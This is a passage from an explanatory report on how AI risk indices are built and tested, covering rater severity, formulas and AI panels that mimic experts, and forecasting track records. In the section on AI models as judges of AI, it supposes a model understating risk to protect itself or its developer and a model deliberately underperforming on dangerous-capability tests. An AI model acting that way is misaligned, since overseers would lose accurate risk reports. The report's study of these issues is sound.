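That assumption may be wrong, because specialists might be stricter in their own field, where they notice more faults. The organisers can test it by asking Lena to grade governance too. If her average is about 2.5, a single adjustment for Omar is reasonable. If it is 3.0, Omar is stricter on governance than on security, and the adjustment would be too small.

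With more raters, the organisers can estimate everyone's strictness together in a rater-severity model. One version, the many-facet Rasch model, is used to analyse the marking of essays and language tests. It has the form:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = q − d − s − tₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade just below. q is the company's quality, d is the difficulty of doing well in the domain, s is the rater's severity, and tₖ is the difficulty of moving up to grade k. Because each grade has its own t, the step from D to C can differ in size from the step from B to A. But the domains that raters grade must overlap enough to link all the raters, directly or through other raters. If two groups of raters never grade the same domain, the model can't separate the groups' severity from the difficulty of their domains.

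Small panels make these estimates rough. If random error in each grade has a standard deviation of 0.7, and two raters both grade nine companies in one domain, the estimated difference in their strictness has a standard error of about 0.33, so a true difference of half a point would be hard to distinguish from chance. Three shared domains would reduce the standard error to about 0.19, but the raters would have to grade subjects they know less well. Organisers could instead give all raters a few short invented case files that don't require specialist knowledge.

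The adjustment also makes raters comparable without showing which of them is right. Omar may be strict because he noticed that companies don't enforce their own policies, and raising his grades would then lose that information. The organisers should ask Lena and Omar to explain their grades for the same companies before adjusting them.

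## Can measured indicators or AI models reproduce a panel's judgement?

A formula that turns measured indicators into a risk level, or a group of AI models that answer in the experts' place, can come close to a panel's judgement on narrow questions similar to ones experts have already answered. Nobody has shown that either can reproduce a panel's judgement of catastrophic risk. A method that could would let a publisher convene the panel only occasionally and still update the level in between. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, during which developers may release several new models.

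### Fitting a rule to a panel's judgements

To calibrate an index against experts, the publisher needs many cases that both can rate. Suppose a panel reads 60 case files on AI systems and rates the risk from each on a scale from 0 to 10. Every file includes two indicators that run from 0 to 100, one for dangerous capabilities and one for safeguards. An analyst picks 40 files at random and finds the weights that bring a simple formula closest to the panel's average ratings:

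rating = 4 + 0.05 × capability − 0.04 × safeguards

A system that scores 80 for capability and 50 for safeguards gets 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. (If the panel gave probabilities, the analyst would fit their log-odds, so that no prediction could fall below 0% or rise above 100%.)

The analyst then predicts the panel's ratings of the other 20 files, which were not used to set the weights. Suppose the formula's predictions are off by 0.7 points on average. If giving every file the same average rating would be off by 1.8 points, the indicators clearly help. If a second panel of similar experts would differ from the first by 0.6 points, the formula matches the first panel's ratings nearly as closely as another panel would.

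*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to judge AI-written answers about the news, but with an AI model in place of the formula. Experts first agreed on written standards and labelled a set of answers. Engineers then adjusted the AI judge until it reproduced the labels, without changing the experts' standards. On held-back answers, two experts' labels for political neutrality had an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The AI judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. The two scores can't be compared directly, so they don't show whether the judge agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. When judging the quality of cited sources, the AI judge did much better than AI models that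 had not been fitted to the experts' labels.

All the authors are affiliated with Forum AI, the company behind the system, so an outside replication would be useful. News answers are an easier subject than AI risk, because there are thousands of them and an expert can read each case in full.

### Why a rule can beat the people it copies

Researchers have compared formulas with human judgement since the 1920s, when they tried to predict which prisoners would break parole. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1954 and concluded that statistical rules generally did at least as well as clinicians. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) quotes a 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, which found that clinicians failed to beat the formula even when they had information that it lacked. Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word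 on Algorithmic Decision Making* that formulas do at least as well as people almost by definition when there are few possible outcomes, a computer can read the data and predictions are judged on accuracy.

Analysts fitted those formulas to known outcomes, which don't exist for AI catastrophes. But a formula can also do well when fitted only to a judge's past ratings, a technique psychologists call bootstrapping. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined many studies and found that these models were more accurate than the judges. The advantage was larger where researchers could check the answers against an objective criterion. According to *Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2013), the result holds even for formulas that weight every indicator equally.

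The model's advantage is consistency. Suppose a doctor's considered view of a patient's risk is 4 out of 10, but she says 3 when she is in a hurry and 5 after a bad week. A formula fitted to hundreds of her ratings averages out these swings and gives 4 every time. But it also keeps her consistent mistakes, so if she always underrates the risk to older patients, the formula will too.

A formula also can't account for anything outside its indicators. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. A formula based on his habits would still predict that he'll go this week. If criminals stole a model and stripped out its safeguards, a panel would react at once, but the formula for the 60 case files would give the same rating unless someone updated the safeguards score.

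### Why nobody can fit a rule to the clock

IMD's clock has had five readings, and IMD says it considers three dimensions of AI. The simplest rule would be:

minutes to midnight = c + w₁ × sophistication + w₂ × autonomy + w₃ × execution

Even if IMD released its scores for the three dimensions, the rule would still have four unknown numbers, the three weights and the constant c. Four numbers can match almost any four readings exactly, which leaves only one of the five readings to test the rule. Random numbers in place of the three sets of scores would explain 75% of the variation in the five readings on average, and more than 90% about 40% of the time.

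A good fit is even less impressive because the readings follow a steady trend. A straight line based only on the number of months since the launch, with no information about AI, explains about 96% of their variation. Anything that rose fairly steadily from 2024 to 2026 would fit about as well, including benchmark scores and quantities unrelated to AI. The same line puts the clock at about 12 minutes in December 2026, when IMD's page still showed 18.

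The Future of Life Institute has more cases but also more indicators, and nine companies are too few to determine the weights of 37 indicators. Even for existential safety alone, fitting four indicators and a constant would leave only four degrees of freedom to test the fit. Information sharing has ten indicators, more than the number of companies. Earlier editions add fewer new cases than they seem to, because many of the companies are the same and have much the same policies.

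Both publishers could avoid this problem by having their experts rate case files, either on past AI systems or on invented ones. At two minutes a file, 60 files would take two hours. With invented files, the organisers can vary one indicator at a time. In real cases, capability and spending on safety may rise together, so an analyst can't tell which the experts were responding to.

### Asking experts for the rule itself

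Experts can also state directly how their estimates would change with an indicator. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and questioned nine of them about ransomware attacks on small companies. Its risk model multiplies the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. With invented figures, 10 groups × 200 attempts × 5% × $100,000 gives expected damage of $10 million a year.

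Murray and colleagues inferred risk from two benchmarks of AI models' hacking ability, which were the study's key risk indicators. They explain that an indicator should be relevant to the part of the risk model it informs, and that the best AI systems should still score well below the maximum. They also wanted tests whose tasks they could rank by difficulty, so that the hardest task an AI model can do summarises its ability.

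For each part of the risk model, the experts considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the part's value if criminals had full access to an AI model that could reliably do that task but nothing harder. With ten parts and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. They did this twice, following the IDEA protocol.

The five answers give five points on a curve, and the analyst can estimate the values between them. If an expert puts the chance of success at 40% for one task and 50% for the next, a model halfway between them gets 45%. When a new AI model comes out, the analyst can use its benchmark results to read a risk estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again. A good check would be to occasionally show the experts everything known about a new model and compare their fresh estimates with the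 curve.

SaferAI combined the estimates by simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, samples a value for every part of the model from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of total damage that includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Taking all the values in a run from the same expert keeps related answers together, such as a high number of attackers and high damage from each attack.

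The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The larger disagreement may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit of 100%. But total damage is proportional to each quantity, so disagreement about a quantity produces proportional disagreement about the damage.

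Some answers suggest that 50 estimates were too many. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline figure for a world without AI and gave a value only a third of it, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

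Neither of the benchmarks used as indicators tests the ability to deceive people, which matters in many cyberattacks. The experts therefore had to guess a model's skill at deception from its skill at technical puzzles.

### Where AI-simulated experts differed from people

SaferAI built nine risk models but had the resources to collect human estimates of AI's effect for only one, on ransomware. For the others it used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. To test this method, SaferAI also had Claude answer the ransomware questions.

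The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply when the estimates are combined. In the invented example, if the AI's estimates of the number of groups, the attempts and the damage were each half the experts', expected damage would fall from $10 million to $1.25 million, even with the same chance of success. In the study, the human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI's.

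The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. They sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI model that could do a harder task, although their instructions said that such a model could also do all the easier ones. The researchers warn that the AI-based totals may be too low, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly reports that five AI models rated the risks in a set of security scenarios lower than human professionals did. Nearly all the models' ratings were near the bottom of the scale. Later results show that the error depends on the model, so a publisher can't correct every model's ratings by multiplying them by the same factor.

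### Testing a panel of AI models

Lorenz and Fritz went further and automated the whole Delphi procedure, with an AI mediator and five AI panellists, each with a different invented background. Because the right answers to most questions about risk can't be observed, they propose two tests that any reliable estimator must pass. It must be accurate and well calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates must respond to relevant evidence. An estimator that fails either test is unfit for use, but passing both doesn't prove that it is right about the questions whose answers can't be observed. They count agreement with human experts and sound reasoning as further support.

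For the first test, the AI panels predicted how often a given AI agent had succeeded on a hacking benchmark, after seeing descriptions and results of other agents. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates, and the average error in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Correlation, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Error, GPT-5.1 | Error, Claude Opus 4.1 | Error from guessing the average |
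|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Memorisation can't explain most of the models' accuracy, though they could have memorised some Cybench results during training. When the researchers asked the models for those results with no other information, the errors were about three to four times as large.

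Differences between types of task inflate the BountyBench correlations. Agents are far better at fixing security flaws than at finding them, so predicting the average for each type of task is enough to give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the AI panels' correlation was about 0.71.

The second test hid the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and became negative on the other two benchmarks. The panels had therefore been using what they knew about the agents, as a competent expert would.

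The panellists' ranges of plausible values did worse, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as confidence intervals, so an index that used AI panellists would need another way to express uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz suggest looking at how far different AI models disagree, and at how much the panellists' answers vary before they see one another's.

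Passing these tests is also much easier than judging catastrophic risk. The panels predicted success rates, many of them between 10% and 90%, for agents similar to ones they had just seen. As with human experts, accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities.

### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, by SaferAI, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to succeed at one task with AI help. The two panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of only 5.0 points, so they must have differed from the second panel's by at least 11.6. An AI panel can't match both human panels when they disagree, so a publisher has to decide which experts it is trying to reproduce.

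The second was SaferAI's ransomware study. The AI panels again came close to the human medians on probabilities, but not always on quantities. For the most capable AI model that the experts considered, the medians were:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

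Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attempts a year from the human experts' figures, 8,400 from GPT-5.1's and 157,500 from Claude Opus 4.1's. GPT-5.1's result is somewhat below the experts' and Claude Opus 4.1's is far above it, so no single correction would fix both.

On ransom payments, both AI panels started far below the human experts. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about that average, but the AI panellists' reasoning showed that four of the five on each panel had multiplied it by 30% and so started from $165,000. When the researchers reworded the question, all ten started within 6% of $550,000.

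Discussion made this mistake worse. One Claude panellist had interpreted the question correctly and estimated $575,000, but it cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing that the others were much lower. Human panels can go wrong in the same way, but an AI panel is much cheaper to rerun once someone finds the problem. One run of the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 cost about $11.

In the third study, glaciologists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Under strong warming, their median for 2050 was 120 millimetres, about twice the median of either AI panel. The glaciologists gave their estimates in 2019, and when the researchers gave GPT-5.1 observations made since then, its medians fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that an AI panel's estimates can be updated quickly with new evidence, but not that the lower figures are better.

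### Agreement without independence

Five characters played by one AI model are much less diverse than their invented backgrounds suggest, and are closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five. In the repeat of the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model gave first-round answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same character played by different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After mediation, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

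In one comparison, asking many AI models did not reproduce the spread of expert opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, their median was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' median matches neither the researchers' median nor their mean, and the models' narrow range does not reflect how much the researchers disagree.

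Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys of experts. They mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. An index that averaged these answers would partly count old surveys again, and if newspapers reported its 10%, future models could learn from those reports. However, the models were given only the question, whereas Lorenz and Fritz's panellists had a detailed briefing. AI models may be more useful for working through new evidence than for giving an overall opinion.

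A formula or AI model that reproduces a panel's judgement perfectly also reproduces the errors its members share. The held-back cases can't reveal these errors, because the same panel rated those cases. The formula or model can also make the errors harder to see, because its output may look like independent support for the experts who shaped it.

### AI models as judges of AI

Using AI to assess the dangers of AI is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that as models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their estimates may become biased in ways that are hard to detect. A model that had learned to protect its developer or itself might understate the risk. Policymakers may also distrust an AI panel, even if it forecasts as well as people do.

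A formula based on indicators avoids part of this problem because it applies the same arithmetic to every model, but it still depends on accurate test results. If a model recognises a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately does badly, its risk rating will be too low.

Jackson and colleagues suggest combining AI estimates with human oversight. SaferAI, for example, had a cybersecurity expert check all of its AI-generated values. Murray and colleagues describe a way to test such a reviewer and tried it on the part of the model that covers a world without AI. They secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but a reviewer checking thousands of values would probably be less thorough. A publisher could also have human experts answer a random sample of the questions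 without seeing the AI's answers, which would show whether the AI's answers were diverging from the experts'.

### When to refit

Benchmarks become less useful for telling models apart as AI improves. Once two models can both solve every task on a test, they get the same risk estimate, even if one is far more dangerous. The publisher then needs a harder test and new expert judgements for it. To avoid a sudden jump in the index, the publisher can run both tests on the same models for a while, much as statisticians do when they replace goods in a price index.

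Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often to update risk models. They generally thought that a fixed schedule was not enough and that changes in the evidence should also prompt an update, such as a much more capable AI model or the failure of an important assumption. A publisher should also refit its formula when the panel's membership changes, because new members may judge the same evidence differently.

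Regular checks can catch less obvious changes. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of their test questions from one round to the next and replace the rest. Similarly, a risk index's panel could rate a few case files every few months, some old and some new. If the experts now rate the old files higher than before, their standards have changed. If they rate the old files as before but the formula's predictions are far from their ratings of the new ones, the indicators no longer capture what the experts are worried about, and the formula may need a new indicator as well as refitted weights.

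## How can an index be tested before the event it warns of?

The catastrophes that AI risk indices warn of are too rare to show, within anyone's lifetime, whether an index and its panel are right.

Suppose one index puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 2%. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance if the lower figure is right and a 98% chance if the higher one is. Each safe year therefore favours the lower figure by 0.99 / 0.98, or about 1.01 to 1. For the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1, the world would need n safe years, where:

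n = ln 20 / ln(0.99 / 0.98) ≈ 295

The risk is unlikely to stay the same for three centuries anyway.

Even a much wider disagreement can be hard to settle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%. If the world reaches 2100 without such a catastrophe, that outcome will favour the sceptics' estimate by only 1.25 to 1 (0.9988 / 0.80).

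If one index put the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another put it at 2%, the catastrophe would favour the second by about 2 to 1, which is still weak evidence. And if a single index had risen from 1% to 2% in the year before the catastrophe, nobody could tell whether the danger had doubled or the earlier reading had been too low.

Testing is much easier where events are common. *The knowability of the future* uses about a million settled contracts from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and finds that the markets' probabilities were highly calibrated. Insurers can likewise check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts that found nothing comparable for AI, because the catastrophes haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes, but waiting for them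 would mean waiting for the disaster the model should help prevent. The participants didn't agree on what weaker standard would be good enough, but they suggested testing parts of a model, which is possible now.

### Forecasts that have already resolved

One partial test is to score the panel on questions that resolve soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can calibrate forecasters directly on the arrival of AI that matches people across most intellectual work. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback in this field is slow and that good short-range proxies for the long-range risk are hard to find.

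The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the best test so far. Its 169 superforecasters and experts faced 172 questions. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of them, on subjects including AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups with each other, with educated members of the public and with two simple algorithms. Both groups underestimated AI progress, as the probabilities they gave to what actually happened show:

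| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four outcomes favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together, they are probably closer in weight to one outcome than to four independent ones, because anyone who expected slow progress in general would have missed all four. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

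Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

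Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts might have been more accurate than the superforecasters if more of the questions had been about AI, and less accurate if more had been about green technology.

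Both groups were far more accurate than the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat either an algorithm that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suit simple algorithms. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm.

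The most important result for a risk index is that short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with views of long-range risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. A publisher therefore can't use these accuracy scores to choose between the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the experts' estimate of 3%.

There may still be a link that 38 questions are too few to reveal. If only a third of the variation in people's scores reflected skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.17. Skill at short-range questions also may not transfer. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 292 million trades on two prediction markets and found that calibration varied with the subject and with how far away the event was. The same doubt about transfer applies to seed questions, and adding more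 benchmark questions wouldn't remove it.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, but some of them will test how well people predict expert opinion rather than events. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a similar question for the institute's standing panel, LEAP. That question resolves "yes" if more than half of the panellists agree that such a system exists.

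### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
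| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
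| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that what the leaders promised in 6 months would take 6 to 18 months.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had some reason to notice forecasts that were too slow. But the institute's review, which scored every tournament question that had resolved, found the same error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023 found it too. Forecasters have kept making this mistake. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander,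 2026) reports that, as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. The best-known is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that ends in superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

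A panel can at least correct its errors quickly as questions resolve. Todd traces his early errors to two causes. He expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, and he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when one from 10% to 20% would have been a better comparison. He had fixed both by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

### Why faster progress doesn't prove greater risk

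A risk estimate depends on how soon AI becomes powerful and how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe. Benchmark results are evidence only about the timing, so a forecaster who underestimated AI's abilities may still have been right about the danger, or even have overestimated it.

LEAP's forecasts show how much an error about timing matters. The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose an expert accepts both figures and treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If recent results lead her to raise the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her overall estimate should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. Those results are not evidence that the 2% and 10% estimates were right.

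The gap between forecasters' risk estimates also came mostly from disagreement about what powerful AI would do, and only partly from disagreement about when it would arrive. Even when superforecasters from the 2022 tournament assumed that AI would replace human labour by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk stayed below the experts' median estimate without that assumption.

AI's effects on the world may also lag behind its abilities. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. If catastrophes require society to hand AI a great deal of control, they may lag too. But criminals can use a better hacking tool without waiting for companies to reorganise their work. Faster progress also leaves governments less time to prepare, which both optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel gave as a reason for higher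 risk. Raising a risk estimate when AI improves faster than expected is fair, but how much to raise it depends on judgements that no benchmark can check.

### Smaller harms and near misses

Counting smaller harms tests the link between abilities and damage more directly. In some fields, scientists can extend the pattern from small events to large ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of asteroids. Astronomers can use the thousands of small impacts on record to estimate how often an object large enough to cause a global catastrophe would hit.

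Suppose a publisher tries this with AI and counts 100 incidents in a year that cost at least $1 million, of which 20 cost at least $10 million. The number falls to a fifth when the cost rises tenfold. If that pattern holds for four more tenfold increases, up to $100 billion, there would be 20 / 5⁴ = 0.032 disasters of that size a year, or one every 31 years. But chance could easily have produced 15 or 25 of the larger incidents instead of 20. With 15, the same method gives one disaster every 130 years, and with 25, one every 10 years.

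The pattern may not hold for large harms. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, objects that there are far too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that any such trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people are worried about. Asteroid risk doesn't have this second problem, because asteroids don't become more capable over time.

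Forecasts of medium-sized harms can test a panel sooner than forecasts of catastrophe can. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost at least $100 billion by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, the evidence will favour the panel's forecast over a forecast of 10% by a ratio of about 6 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the 10% forecast by about 2.4 to 1. Either result would help show whether the panel tends to exaggerate, though the panel could be right about harms of this size and wrong about extinction.

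Near misses can reveal a fault in a risk model before any harm occurs. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of dangerous requests. The developer assumes that they fail independently, so it expects one dangerous request in 1,000 to get past all three. To test this, it runs each of 1,000 dangerous requests through every safeguard. If the assumption is right, about 27 requests should get past exactly two safeguards. If 60 do, the safeguards tend to miss the same requests, and the true rate for all three is probably higher than one in 1,000.

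Outside a developer's own tests, the records are much worse. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did, and that lists of software vulnerabilities rarely note whether AI played a part. Companies also tend to publicise successes more than failures. Better reporting can raise the number of reported incidents even when the danger hasn't changed. Workshop participants suggested a neutral body to which companies could report without going straight to a regulator, like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System for near misses.

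### Forecasts that depend on named developments

Experts can also say what they expect if a particular development occurs. In a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would be affected, under several hypothetical developments. If one of these occurs, the organisers can compare the forecasts with what follows.

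The Forecasting Research Institute did this on a larger scale for cybercrime. LEAP's experts forecast the losses that Americans would report to the FBI, in billions of dollars a year:

| Year | If AI progress is slow to 2030 | If AI progress is rapid to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | 31 |
| 2028 | 35 | 50 |
| 2031 | 46 | 70 |

The FBI publishes a figure for losses every year, but nobody will know for certain which scenario's forecasts to compare the 2026 and 2028 figures with until the scenarios end in 2030. Even then, only one scenario's forecasts can be scored, and neither can be if progress falls between the two. The FBI's figures also include losses from crimes committed without AI.

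Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what caused what. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if one party wins an election. The answer may be yes only because voters turn to that party when the economy is already bad. Similarly, serious AI incidents may be more likely in a year when a government blocks the release of a model, because governments block models when they see danger. It would be a mistake to infer from that forecast that blocking releases causes incidents.

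Researchers can study this problem in a setting where the truth is known. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to test AI forecasters. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to measure how often two events go together and whether one causes the other. About a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Success in a game wouldn't prove that AI forecasters, or human experts, can do the same for AI policy.

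### Coherence checks

Some errors show up without any outcome, because a set of probabilities can contradict itself. The chance of an event can't be lower than the chance that it happens in one particular way:

P(catastrophe) ≥ P(warning event) × P(catastrophe, if the warning event happens)

An example in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) fails this check by accident. In it, someone puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the existential risk estimate to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. Either that estimate was too low, or the person would be overreacting to the attack.

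Her other character is consistent. He puts the risk at 10% and gives the attack an 80% chance. He would raise his estimate to 10.2% if the attack happens, and should lower it to 9.2% if it doesn't, since 0.8 × 10.2% + 0.2 × 9.2% = 10%.

A publisher could run such checks on every panellist. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts for the probability of a global catastrophe from AI and from any cause, then divided each person's first answer by their second. Assuming rapid progress, the median ratio was 67%. Anyone with a ratio above 100% must have misread a question or made a slip. Fixing such mistakes makes the data cleaner, but someone who gives every disaster a probability of zero will pass all of these checks.

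### Saying in advance what would move the reading

A stronger version of the same idea is for the publisher to commit in advance to how the index will respond to news. Suppose an index gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2035. Its publisher announces that the reading will rise to 8% if a certain dangerous ability appears within a year, and puts the chance of that at 30%. If the year passes without it, the reading must fall to about 3.7%, because the two possible readings, weighted by their chances, must average to the current 5% (0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 3.7% ≈ 5%). If the publisher raises the reading for bad news but leaves it unchanged otherwise, outsiders can see within a year that it has contradicted its own numbers.

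So nobody should be able to predict which way such an index will move on average. If its publisher expects it to be higher next year, the publisher should raise it now. This applies only to an index of a fixed event with a fixed deadline. An index of present danger can reasonably rise year after year as AI improves. IMD's clock has moved forward four times out of four, but IMD hasn't given its readings a deadline, so the moves don't show whether IMD is ignoring good news.

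The conditions announced in advance for moving an index need careful wording. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The models were already on the market, so the order didn't count as restricting an initial release. Publishers who had promised to move their index if a government restricted a release would likewise have had to choose between the promise's wording and its purpose.

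For a risk model with many parts, Jackson and colleagues suggest a register that lists each assumption, the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. It would typically include estimates of how often criminals try a certain attack, how much skill each step takes and how well the usual defences work. The maintainers could then check the register against new threat reports or usage logs to see which estimates no longer hold. Much of this data belongs to AI companies and governments, so an independent publisher could keep the register but might struggle to update it.

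### Testing parts of a model with controlled trials

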